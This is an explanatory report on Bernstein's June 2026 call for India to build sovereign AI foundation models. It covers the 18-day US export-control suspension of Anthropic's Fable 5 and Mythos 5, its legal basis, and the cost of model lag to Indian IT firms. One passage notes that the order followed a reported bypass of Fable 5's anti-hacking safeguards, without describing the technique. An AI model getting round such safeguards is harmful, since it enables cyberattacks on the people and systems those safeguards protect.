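# Bernstein's June 2026 call for India to build its own AI foundation models

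## What Bernstein said, and the terms it used

Bernstein is a brokerage that researches companies and industries for investors and executes their trades. In June 2026 it warned that India must build its own artificial intelligence (AI) foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that chatbots and coding tools run on, or remain dependent on American and Chinese ones. Indian newspapers reduced the warning to the slogan that India needs its own "DeepSeek", after the Chinese company whose low-cost, capable models surprised the industry in early 2025.

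The French bank Societe Generale owns 51% of Bernstein and the American asset manager AllianceBernstein owns the rest. According to IFR's *Bernstein JV to deepen coverage as SG steps up in ECM* (2026), the venture started operating in April 2024 and covers about 1,200 companies, around 75 of them Indian. Societe Generale's *Introducing a new Cash Equities Champion* lists an office in Mumbai and describes a business that serves companies, financial institutions and institutional investors. Bernstein's research goes to those customers, and S&P Global (2026) also distributes it through a data service to approved clients and holders of a research licence. The public therefore knows the June report through news coverage, and in some cases through summaries of that coverage.

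That makes even basic facts about it hard to establish. Outlook Business covered the report on 22 June, as did the news agency IANS, in a story Prokerala ran as *India must build foundational AI models to avoid foreign dependence* (2026). Neither story gives the report's title, author or publication date. Two Bernstein analysts, Venugopal Garre and Nikhil Arela, signed an open letter with a similar warning in April, as Moneylife's *Bernstein Writes Open Letter to PM Modi* (2026) reported. They may also have written the June report, but that is a guess. A separate Bernstein report from the same month forecasts that expensive frontier models will serve specialised work while cheaper ones take the mainstream, according to *AI Market to Split Between Premium and Low-Cost Models* (2026), an 18 June story by the news agency ANI.

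A second wave of coverage came on 28 and 29 June. Both waves came when the subject was unusually topical. Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models* reported that on 12 June the US government had ordered the American company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

### A hospital chatbot, taken apart

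Suppose a hospital in Pune puts a chatbot on its website to book appointments and answer patients' questions. In this debate, the chatbot would be called an application, meaning a product built for a particular use. Its developer has to connect it to the hospital's calendar, write instructions about what it must never advise, and test it in Marathi, but a foundation model generates the replies. When a patient asks whether to fast before a blood test, the application sends the question and the developer's instructions to the model, then displays the text that comes back.

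A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data so that many different products can run on it. The model behind the hospital's chatbot may also be behind a bank's helpdesk and a programmer's coding tool. The main kind of foundation model is the large language model (LLM), which handles text. An LLM takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its reply one token at a time, calculating at each step which token is likely to come next. Makers usually charge by the token, so the hospital's bill grows with the length of the questions and answers.

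The model's parameters determine those calculations. A large model has billions of parameters, and their count is a rough measure of its size. Training sets the parameters. The maker runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the token that followed, and adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction slightly likelier, repeating this a vast number of times. The training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The chips that perform them are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and anyone who rents them pays by the GPU-hour, which is one chip for one hour.

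Inference, the other half, is running the finished model to answer a request, such as a question typed by a patient. A single answer costs very little compared with training, but the hospital needs inference constantly, whereas the maker trains a given model once. Training and inference can also happen in different countries, which is why the next distinction matters so much to Bernstein's argument.

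A hosted model runs on its maker's computers, and the hospital's application reaches it over the internet. If the maker stops serving the application's requests, the chatbot stops working, even though the hospital's own software hasn't changed. TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* (2026) treated the June order as this kind of problem for Indian banks, telecoms companies and public agencies, one of business continuity as much as national ambition.

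The public can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. The hospital, or an Indian company working for it, can copy the file to its own machines and run inference there. The maker cannot take the file back, but it can decline to publish the next version, and the hospital still needs chips to run the old one.

A country might want a frontier model, which is one of the most capable foundation models at a given time. Models now keep that status for only months; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had it in June 2026. A country might also want a domain-specific model, which its developer has trained or adapted for a single field. A hospital chain with millions of scans and case notes could train such a model from scratch. It could also fine-tune somebody else's open-weight model, which means continuing that model's training on the hospital chain's own records, and this is far cheaper.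 Both models would be domain-specific, but the fine-tuned one would still be built on another developer's foundation model.

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can keep running and improving without another country's permission. Writers differ on how much this has to cover. The Competition Commission of India divides the AI industry into four layers, which Kapoor and Saad list as compute, foundation models, tools and applications. The industry calls such a set of layers a "stack". If the Pune chatbot ran on an Indian model and imported GPUs, it would be sovereign in the model layer but dependent on other countries for compute. According to press accounts, Bernstein called for both sovereign LLMs and a "sovereign AI stack", and the second is a much larger demand.

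Press reports attribute five main claims to Bernstein. Much of what follows is reporters' paraphrase, and even the quoted phrases may not be exact. Outlook Business quotes Bernstein as calling AI "no longer a luxury but a strategic necessity". A summary on the website of O.P. Jindal Global University (JGU), *Bernstein Warns India Risks "AI Blackout" Without Sovereign AI Stack*, has "necessity, not a luxury". Either Bernstein used both phrases or someone shortened one of them. The JGU page is also a less direct source than the others because it is based on an Economic Times article headed "India at risk of AI blackout".

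### Claim 1: foreign governments can withdraw access

An export control is a government rule that forbids supplying a technology to foreigners, or requires a licence to do so. Outlook Business paraphrases Bernstein as saying that these restrictions began with critical minerals and semiconductor equipment, then spread to GPUs, and now cover frontier models. It quotes Bernstein's conclusion that "foundational models will no longer be SaaS products, but critical resources". SaaS is "software as a service", in which a customer rents a program over the internet and expects to keep it for as long as it pays the bills. The Pune hospital treats its model this way, and Bernstein thinks the hospital should stop doing so.

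Nearly every report repeated Bernstein's comparison with fighter jets, which makes the same point. Prokerala quotes it as "AI is the next fighter jet". The government of a country that makes advanced combat aircraft decides who can buy them, and only a few countries get the best. Prokerala also lists nuclear energy and semiconductors as earlier technologies for which, in Bernstein's view, geopolitics rather than the free market decided who had access. The JGU university summary extends the analogy to export versions, saying that emerging markets receive only older, downgraded models.

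The comparison fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. An air force keeps a jet once it is delivered, whatever happens later to spare parts and upgrades, and a downloaded model is in roughly the same position. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers. Bernstein presumably has hosted models in mind when it warns, in Outlook Business' paraphrase, that a change of policy could restrict access "overnight" (the reporter's word). In that account, Bernstein is worried about enterprise software, defence and space technology; JGU lists finance instead of enterprise software.

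### Claim 2: Indian firms would then work "one or two generations" behind

The phrase in quotation marks comes from Prokerala, and the sentence around it is the agency's. Bernstein says that if India keeps relying on foreign models, its firms could have to work with systems one or two generations older than those available in the United States and China. According to the same story, even Indian companies with deep engineering talent would struggle to compete if they had to build on old models while start-ups elsewhere built on new ones. For example, if two companies with equally good programmers bid to supply the Pune hospital, the one that couldn't use this year's model would be at a disadvantage.

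*India Risks Permanent Dependence On Foreign AI Tools*, Kanchwala's Free Press Journal article of 29 June, gives a slightly wider version, in which either a delay in access or an outright ban does the damage. In *China's AI price war is exposing India's biggest weakness*, Das (2026) adds the possibility that access becomes much more expensive, but poses it as her own question. Her figures on the price and use of Chinese models come from a report by another brokerage, Jefferies.

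None of these accounts specifies how many months a "generation" is or puts a monetary figure on the lag. In the June coverage, the word "permanent", which gives the warning much of its force in the headlines, comes from the reporters. However, Moneylife's headline on Bernstein's April letter quotes the phrase "permanent consumer".

### Claim 3: value is moving from applications to models

This claim is about who earns the money, even if nobody cuts off access. India's large information technology (IT) companies grew by building software and services on platforms developed in other countries. Kanchwala reports that Bernstein doubts this method will work again, because AI shifts value creation towards whoever owns the foundation model. She quotes Bernstein's term "intelligence layer" and reports its view that India must own the models that underpin business software, defence systems, healthcare,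 finance and scientific research. Business Today's *India needs its own DeepSeek to avoid AI dependence, warns Bernstein* (2026) paraphrases Bernstein as making much the same point, that owning applications alone is not enough.

For the hospital, the claim would mean that a growing share of what it pays goes to the maker of the model, and that the Indian company that built the chatbot becomes easier to replace. This is an interpretation, since the press accounts don't explain the mechanism in detail. They are clearer about the view Bernstein opposes, which Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) associates with Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, who championed India as the world's "use-case capital" for AI. Yadav's *The fable lesson* (2026) describes how that strategy worked over the past three years. Indian developers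 built applications for farmers, small businesses, hospitals and everyday users, and treated the underlying models like electricity, without asking who had made them. Kapoor and Saad report that 67% of firms in the competition regulator's survey worked only on applications.

Outlook Business and Kanchwala both report, in paraphrase, that Bernstein concedes that building applications on foreign models and investing in data centres still have value. Outlook Business adds that India should reduce its dependence "gradually", which is also the reporter's word. Bernstein's objection to the use-case strategy is therefore narrower than the headlines suggest. It accepts the applications but objects to building them without Indian models underneath. The only direct quotation on this point describes therejected approach as "effectively outsourcing the core AI models".

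### Claim 4: India's lack of a model is structural

Outlook Business quotes Bernstein as saying that "India's absence of a DeepSeek moment is structural rather than a thought-out strategy." In Bernstein's account, India's technology industry grew up around IT services for clients and did not produce large search engines, social networks or messaging platforms of its own, so it never accumulated the organised datasets that such platforms generate and that training requires. Prokerala adds that this lack of data led policymakers and industry leaders to argue for a focus on applications. This explanation contradicts a more flattering one, in which India chose applications after weighing the cost of frontier models and judging them a poor use of money.

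Data is only part of the explanation. Outlook Business says years of services-led growth also held back research capability and talent. Das contrasts this with China, where domestic internet giants produced the data, the researchers and the engineers together. JGU also criticises Indian universities for doing little deep research on building models, and a business culture in which companies find it more rewarding to fine-tune other people's work. According to JGU, Bernstein also said that less than 20% of the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's $1.2 billion AI programme, goes towards building foundation models.

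The accounts seem to conflict about data. According to the university summary, India has a massive amount of it, but in the other accounts Bernstein blames a shortage. Both can be true if the shortage is of organised, proprietary data held by Indian companies, since a billion people can generate a great deal of text and video on platforms those companies don't own.

### Claim 5: India should build domain-specific models and favour local ones

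Bernstein calls for an Indian DeepSeek, but it also makes a recommendation that sounds more modest, saying India can develop domain-specific models from proprietary datasets. Prokerala lists the sectors as healthcare, industrials and defence, while Das lists healthcare, manufacturing, financial services and industrial automation. The Pune hospital shows why healthcare is on both lists, since an American AI company does not automatically have the hospital's records. Das takes Bernstein to mean that India need not immediately replicate OpenAI or DeepSeek. JGU similarly reports that Bernstein advises India to dominate particular sectors instead of trying to beat the United States or China at general AI.

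This leaves the central demand ambiguous. DeepSeek's models are general-purpose foundation models, and a medical model need not be one. An Indian company that trains a medical model from scratch owns the whole model, while one that fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hospital records has a domain-specific product but still depends on a foreign company for the next version of the base model. It is unclear from the press accounts which of these Bernstein means, or whether it sees the specialised models as a first step towards a general one.

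The second half of the remedy concerns the market for these models. The university summary, which gives the fullest account of this part, quotes Bernstein as wanting India to "restrict or pace access to global AI models" while steering capital and talent towards domestic ones. Foreign firms would have to build and operate AI systems inside India, and the government would set the rules without trying to build everything itself. JGU reports that Bernstein compared the approach to China's Great Firewall, the system of blocks and filters behind which Chinese internet companies grew without much foreign competition.

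## How a government can cut off access to a model

Bernstein's argument begins with the claim that a foreign government can take a model away from the people who use it. This had already happened when Indian newspapers reported the warning on 22 June, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been off for ten days.

### From 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict filters on cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in important software.

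The government's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government was concerned that someone had found a way past the safeguards that stop people using Fable 5 for hacking. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide that evening. The letter arrived just before 3 a.m. on Saturday in India, so the word "overnight" in Outlook Business's paraphrase of Bernstein is accurate.

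Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It called the bypass narrow and said other publicly available models could do the same things. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government recalled every model over a finding of this size. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules. Anthropic is an interested party. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control office, later told a House committee that the decision came from "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model".

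The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June that restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" and for foreign staff at those partners and at Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On 30 June the department dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 began to return the next day.

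*US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Lutnick's terms for lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. In its own, more concrete list, Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but rejects harmless coding requests more often, so Indian programmers found Fable 5 slightly more awkward to use when they regained access in July.

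### Why Americans lost the models too

Every request that the Pune hospital's chatbot sends to a hosted model includes the model's name. To withdraw the model, its maker only has to stop answering requests with that name. A few hours were enough because the maker didn't have to recover anything from customers or stop shipments.

Sorting those requests by nationality is much harder, because the maker sees an account and a stream of text, neither of which proves the user's nationality. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that customers of all nationalities share the same cloud service, so a global shutdown was the easiest way to comply.

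The difficulty extends beyond people who log in to a chatbot. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in a client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, that companies build models into internal tools, coding software and autonomous agents, all of which send requests automatically. An American hospital with one Canadian nurse could have broken the rule even if nobody there knew which model its software used.

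An order that named India alone would have been far easier to obey, because online services already block customers by country using billing details and internet addresses. Most Americans would hardly have noticed such an order, and they might have had less reason to press for its repeal. That possibility is a reason not to take too much comfort from how quickly this order ended.

### The letter and its doubtful legal basis

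The directive was an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential letter in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Kessler's office, tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. The text became public when Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Kessler told the committee that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences, and that this one had no interagency review. One department can therefore impose a licence requirement on its own, without first publishing a rule.

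Commerce cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to require a licence for every foreign person.

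A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. If an engineer in Texas gives a foreign colleague there controlled source code, US law treats this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country, even though the code hasn't left Texas. But the rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code, and a person who uses Fable 5 sees only its replies, not its parameters or code. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

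A Harvard Law Review essay predicts that the government will respond by citing distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. On this view, access gradually leaks the technology. The essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can work backwards from it to something like the original source code. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, argued more broadly in a lawsuit on 23 June that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the order a week later.

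None of this would have helped a customer in Pune much. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but complied within hours, because a company that ignores an export control risks severe penalties while it waits for a judge to rule. Even a successful lawsuit would probably restore access too late to prevent the damage.

### What the order left running

Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available, so its customers dropped back a generation but did not lose AI altogether. Commerce chose to name only two models in its letter, however, and it could use the same mechanism on a longer list. Other developers' models also kept running because the letter went to one company. But the government can limit access without an export order. On 26 June, another American developer released its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown.

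Such a letter cannot delete an open-weight model from a machine in India, or the code that a withdrawn model has already written. It also does not bind Chinese or French developers. But *Total Recall*, an analysis by the research firm Forrester, calls switching to a non-US provider the wrong instinct, because European and Chinese models carry export-control risks of their own. Forrester advises against relying on a single supplier.

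Hosting a model locally only partly protects a country from losing access. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* reported that in May the Indian government was pushing Anthropic to run its Claude models inside India, arguing that banks and telecoms companies should not depend on foreign-hosted systems. That would bring the data under Indian jurisdiction. But an American company would still operate the model, and the June letter required a licence for re-exports and for transfers within a foreign country as well as for exports from the United States, so models on Indian servers would have been cut off too.

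### Minerals, machines, chips, models

Bernstein's sequence of widening controls, from minerals to models, doesn't match the actual rules very well if it is read as one policy that keeps tightening.

The best-known mineral controls are China's. Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in August 2023, ten months after the United States restricted advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment together. Bernstein's order would hold if the sequence began with China's reported halt of rare-earth shipments to Japan in 2010, but the mineral and chip controls would still be the actions of two rival governments. On minerals, India and the United States are on the same side. India Gazette's *US-India ties single-most consequential bilateral relationship* describes how India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to rely less on Beijing for chips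 and minerals, in February 2026.

The American controls on chips and equipment targeted China. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, judges in *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) that the controls worked in a narrow sense, since China's leading chipmaker is stuck at an older generation of manufacturing, but that they only partly held back Chinese AI. Its main evidence is DeepSeek, the Chinese company Bernstein wants India to imitate, along with Kimi, a Chinese model family. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes DeepSeek's success partly to failures in how the United States carried out its earlier controls.

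In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced AI chips buyers could import unless they were in one of 18 exempt countries. India was not exempt, and larger purchases would have required assurances between governments, according to Bhandari (2026) in *Build, Not Buy*. The rule also covered the weights of some models, a year and a half before the Anthropic letter. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which TechRepublic notes had not yet taken effect. However, Bhandari reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, has decided that the administration must submit the rescission to Congress before it can formally take effect.

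The United States has also tried to slow the spread of software, including encryption source code and chip-design programs, according to Kapoor and Zutshi. Those controls covered software that one party transfers to another, but in June 2026 the government controlled the use of a service. Greenberg Traurig knows of no earlier case in which the government used export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

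Bernstein is right that governments try to control whatever they currently consider strategic, and that this now includes AI models. Its sequence also implies that controls only tighten, but the evidence for that is weaker. Washington dropped both of the American measures that would have hit India directly, abandoning the Diffusion Rule before it took effect and withdrawing the June order after 18 days.

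### How much the episode proves

The Fable 5 cut-off shows that customers can lose access to a model without notice, even if they have paid their bills and done nothing wrong. It also supports the lower figure in Bernstein's "one or two generations", because customers who lost Fable 5 went back to the model before it. Eighteen days is too short to tell how much that harms a software company.

Washington did not aim the order at India, and British banks, Canadian programmers and Americans lost access to the models too. The government reversed the order eight days after the first reports of Bernstein's warning, and a day or two after a second wave of coverage on 28 and 29 June, which left the warning's main example out of date.

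The June suspension is also a poor guide to how much damage a cut-off could do, because the models had been out for only three days. Forrester says most enterprises had not yet built them into products, and warns that the next suspension may come later in a model's life. Greenberg Traurig was more worried about companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model. If the Pune hospital spent a year testing its chatbot in Marathi on one model and then lost access, it would have to repeat much of that work on a replacement while patients waited.

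Some customers have started looking for alternatives anyway. Risk.net's *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI* found that foreign banks were adding providers because they feared another abrupt withdrawal. In India, Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported that companies were looking at open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, both Chinese. Experts told her newspaper that firms that moved would be slow to return, because each switch requires new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. By industry estimates, India is Anthropic's second-largest market, so this also hurt the United States and may give Washington a reason to hesitate next time.

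### American policy after the order

By mid-July the United States had no general ban on foreign use of frontier models and no settled rule about when it might impose one. Kessler pointed the House committee to a 2 June executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to a frontier model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. When a congressman asked what would make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He expected more rules on releases. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

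General-purpose frontier models are now sold openly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the successor to Fable 5 is available to individuals, companies and developers, directly and through the big American cloud services. The most capable cybersecurity models are available only by invitation, and India has had most of its trouble with these.

### India and the restricted models

Access was already limited before the June order. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, in April, it gave access to about 40 organisations. Bhandari counts 39 American organisations and the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute. ThePrint reported that no Indian bank, government agency or telecoms operator was among them, even as India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, was telling organisations to assume attackers could exploit each newly disclosed software flaw within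 hours. By May the National Payments Corporation of India wanted the model to check UPI, the country's instant payment system, and the software industry's association, Nasscom, had formally requested access, according to The Paypers.

A few Indian organisations gained access when Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing at the start of June. Sources quoted by Metro Vaartha put the number in single digits, from both government and the private sector. MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* adds that the big IT services companies were not on the list. The names are less certain. Vajiram & Ravi's *Project Glasswing*, a study note from an exam-coaching company, lists CERT-In and two other government cybersecurity centres as having access or being in line for it. Since Anthropic said the June order affected only its two newest models, these organisations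 presumably kept the Preview.

India's government responded to the order by asking for assurances while looking for substitutes. S. Krishnan, the top official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, raised the matter at the Pax Silica summit in Washington on 25 June. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), a story by the news agency ANI, quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs." He told Seth (2026), in *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, that American officials had assured India that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off".

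This assurance comes from Krishnan's account of a conversation. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), another ANI story, quotes a named American official, Under Secretary Jacob Helberg. He was vaguer, promising only "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models to trusted partners. Even by Krishnan's account, the assurance covers a model that India already has and doesn't oblige anyone to provide the next one.

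Gupta reported on 6 July that Washington had lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 but kept those on Mythos 5, which India was still asking for. Anthropic and Lutnick both said the export controls on the two models had ended. These accounts can be reconciled, because Anthropic was still working with the US government on which domestic and foreign partners could have Mythos 5. For an Indian agency without access, waiting to be approved would have been little different from needing a licence.

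Krishnan said India could not wait, and his ministry had begun testing critical government code with other models, which he rated at 60–70% of Mythos's capability. He also wanted departments to spend at least 15% of their IT budgets on cybersecurity. Nikhil Narendran, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, told Gupta that India should ask for the treatment given to allies, or at least for published criteria, rather than accept case-by-case permission. Bhandari holds India more responsible because he thinks it has not built the safety institutes and testing systems that might have earned it early access. The only foreign organisation on his list of first recipients was a government body that tests models, and such a body costs far less than a frontier model.

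## What a lag would cost Indian software firms

The phrase "one or two generations" behind is too vague to show how much less an older model can do. One way to measure the gap is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR hires experienced programmers to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time the humans took. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of the work a model can do. The model is usually several times faster than a person at the tasks it completes.

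### Dividing 27 hours by the lag

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, a firm whose models are L months behind the best has models with a time horizon of up to 27 / 2^(L/3.6) hours. A six-month lag reduces the horizon from 27 hours to about 8.5.

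| Months behind | 27 hours divided by | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27 hours |
| 3 | 1.8 | 15 hours |
| 6 | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 12 | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 | 102 | 16 minutes |

The severity of Bernstein's scenario depends on what its analysts mean by a generation. METR added measurements for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025 and for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and by May it listed Opus 4.7 as a recent model. If each of those counts as a generation, a firm two generations behind is four or five months behind and has a model that can still do a long day's work. But GPT-5 entered METR's records in August 2025, GPT-5.5 was a recent model the following May, and GPT-6 Astra was out by November, when Faisal (2026) mentioned it in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. If a generation is the step from GPT-5 to either GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, it takes 9 to 15 months,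 and a lag of two generations would put the firm near the bottom of the table.

METR's older measurement of GPT-5 provides a rough check on the formula. METR put the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 came out about 15 months before the November figures, and the formula gives 1.5 hours for a 15-month lag, so it somewhat overstates the loss. The difference may be because METR has since changed its tasks.

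The table also assumes a constant delay, as if Washington released every new model to India six months late. A ban that held India at today's models would be worse in the long run. Indian firms would lose nothing on the first day, but the ratio between the two time horizons would double every 3.6 months while the ban lasted.

### How far client work resembles the tests

The ratios in the table are more reliable than the hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the newer data, a year's lag divides the time horizon by between 8 and 13, while the 2.7 hours it leaves could be from just over one hour to about six. *On the estimation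 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 models, that tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those that took two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling in length. This makes the 16 minutes in the last row nearly meaningless but supports the rows above it.

A bigger assumption is that client work resembles METR's tasks. METR calls its tasks "cleaner" than real work, because they come with complete instructions and a computer can score the result. It compares them to work for a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. An engineer who has maintained a bank's payment system for ten years knows why odd pieces of code are there and whom to ask before changing them. METR also found that models do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

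Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion. In April, AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, according to MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026). Freelance projects are probably the closest match to what Indian firms sell, though models have improved a lot since then. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at how coding agents, models that carry out programming work step by step on their own, performed inside the company. They completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). A model with a time horizon of 27 hours should complete well over half of all three-hour tasks, not 46%.

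Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to compare models at 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the time horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times longer than on Google's. Faisal gives Naam's time horizons for that work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. An Indian firm and its American rival would face the same messy work, so these short time horizons don't by themselves reduce the cost of a lag. Slower growth would, and Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If the doubling time for client work were, say, 7.2 months, a year's lag would divide the time horizon by 3.2 instead of 10.

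A lag would hurt Indian software firms very little on some work. METR asked models to design tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If even the newest models are weak at deciding what is worth building, a firm with last year's model loses little on that part of a project. It loses most on long, well-specified programming jobs, and Indian IT companies do many of these.

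### How the firms earn their money

India's IT services companies write, test and maintain software for other businesses, mainly in North America and Europe. They employ more than five million people. The largest, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), had 598,056 employees at the end of September 2026, according to IANS's *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore* (2026). Its revenue for the quarter ending that month was about 732 billion rupees, or 1.2 million rupees per employee.

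In the traditional contract, the client pays for engineers' time at a rate well above Indian wages but below what an engineer costs in New York or London. Business Standard's *India's IT giants face identity crisis as AI disrupts traditional biz model* (2026) calls this a "cost-led" model in its summary. Under other contracts, the client pays a fixed price for a project or pays for a result.

AI affects hourly and fixed-price contracts differently. If a client pays by the hour for 100 engineers and a model lets 70 of them do the same work, the client pays for only 70, and the IT company loses 30% of its revenue on that contract. Under a fixed price, the company keeps the savings until the contract is up for renewal, when the client asks for a discount.

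BNP Paribas India studied the July–September results of 15 IT companies and found that clients now "demand pass-back of the productivity gains", as reported in IANS's *IT Q2 results beat low expectations, but demand recovery pushed to FY28* (2026). BNP Paribas India expects the companies' revenue, excluding acquisitions, to be lower in the year to March 2027 than in the previous year. Their shares had fallen by about 23% in 2026 before the results came out.

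Profits have held up much better than sales. The figures below come from *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Operating margin is the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. The growth figures exclude the effect of exchange rate changes.

| Company | Operating margin, July–September 2026 | Change from previous quarter | Revenue growth over a year |
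|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 24% | none | 2.8% |
| Infosys | 21% | none | 1.5% |
| HCLTech | 18.2% | +1.3 points | 2.6% |
| Wipro (IT services revenue) | 16.5% | +0.5 points | 0.6% |
| Tech Mahindra | 14.8% | +0.4 points | 7.2% |

The companies' own use of AI explains part of this. HCLTech told investors that it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation", meaning the fall in what clients pay for the same work. BNP Paribas found that the combined headcount of the companies it studied rose slightly from the previous quarter.

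A lag would reduce Indian software firms' margins because clients base the discounts they demand on what the best available models can do, while a firm's costs depend on the models it can use. In an invented example, a job once took 100 engineers, each costing one unit, and the client paid 125. With this year's model the job takes 70 engineers, so the client insists on paying 90. A company with that model earns 20, a margin of 22%. A company with an older model needs 85 engineers and earns 5, a margin of under 6%. For TCS, each percentage point of margin is worth about 7.3 billion rupees a quarter.

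Low wages would limit the losses. A rival in Ohio with a better model would still have to pay Ohio salaries, so a short lag might reduce Indian companies' profits without losing them contracts. If the restriction applied to nationality, as the June order did, an Indian engineer could not use the model even through an American client's account, and the client would have a reason to move the work back to the United States. The restriction would also apply to the Indian staff of Western consulting companies that compete with TCS and Infosys.

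### How a model's owner could take the profit

If Bernstein is right that value is moving from applications to models, Indian companies could lose out in three obvious ways even if they keep their access to foreign models.

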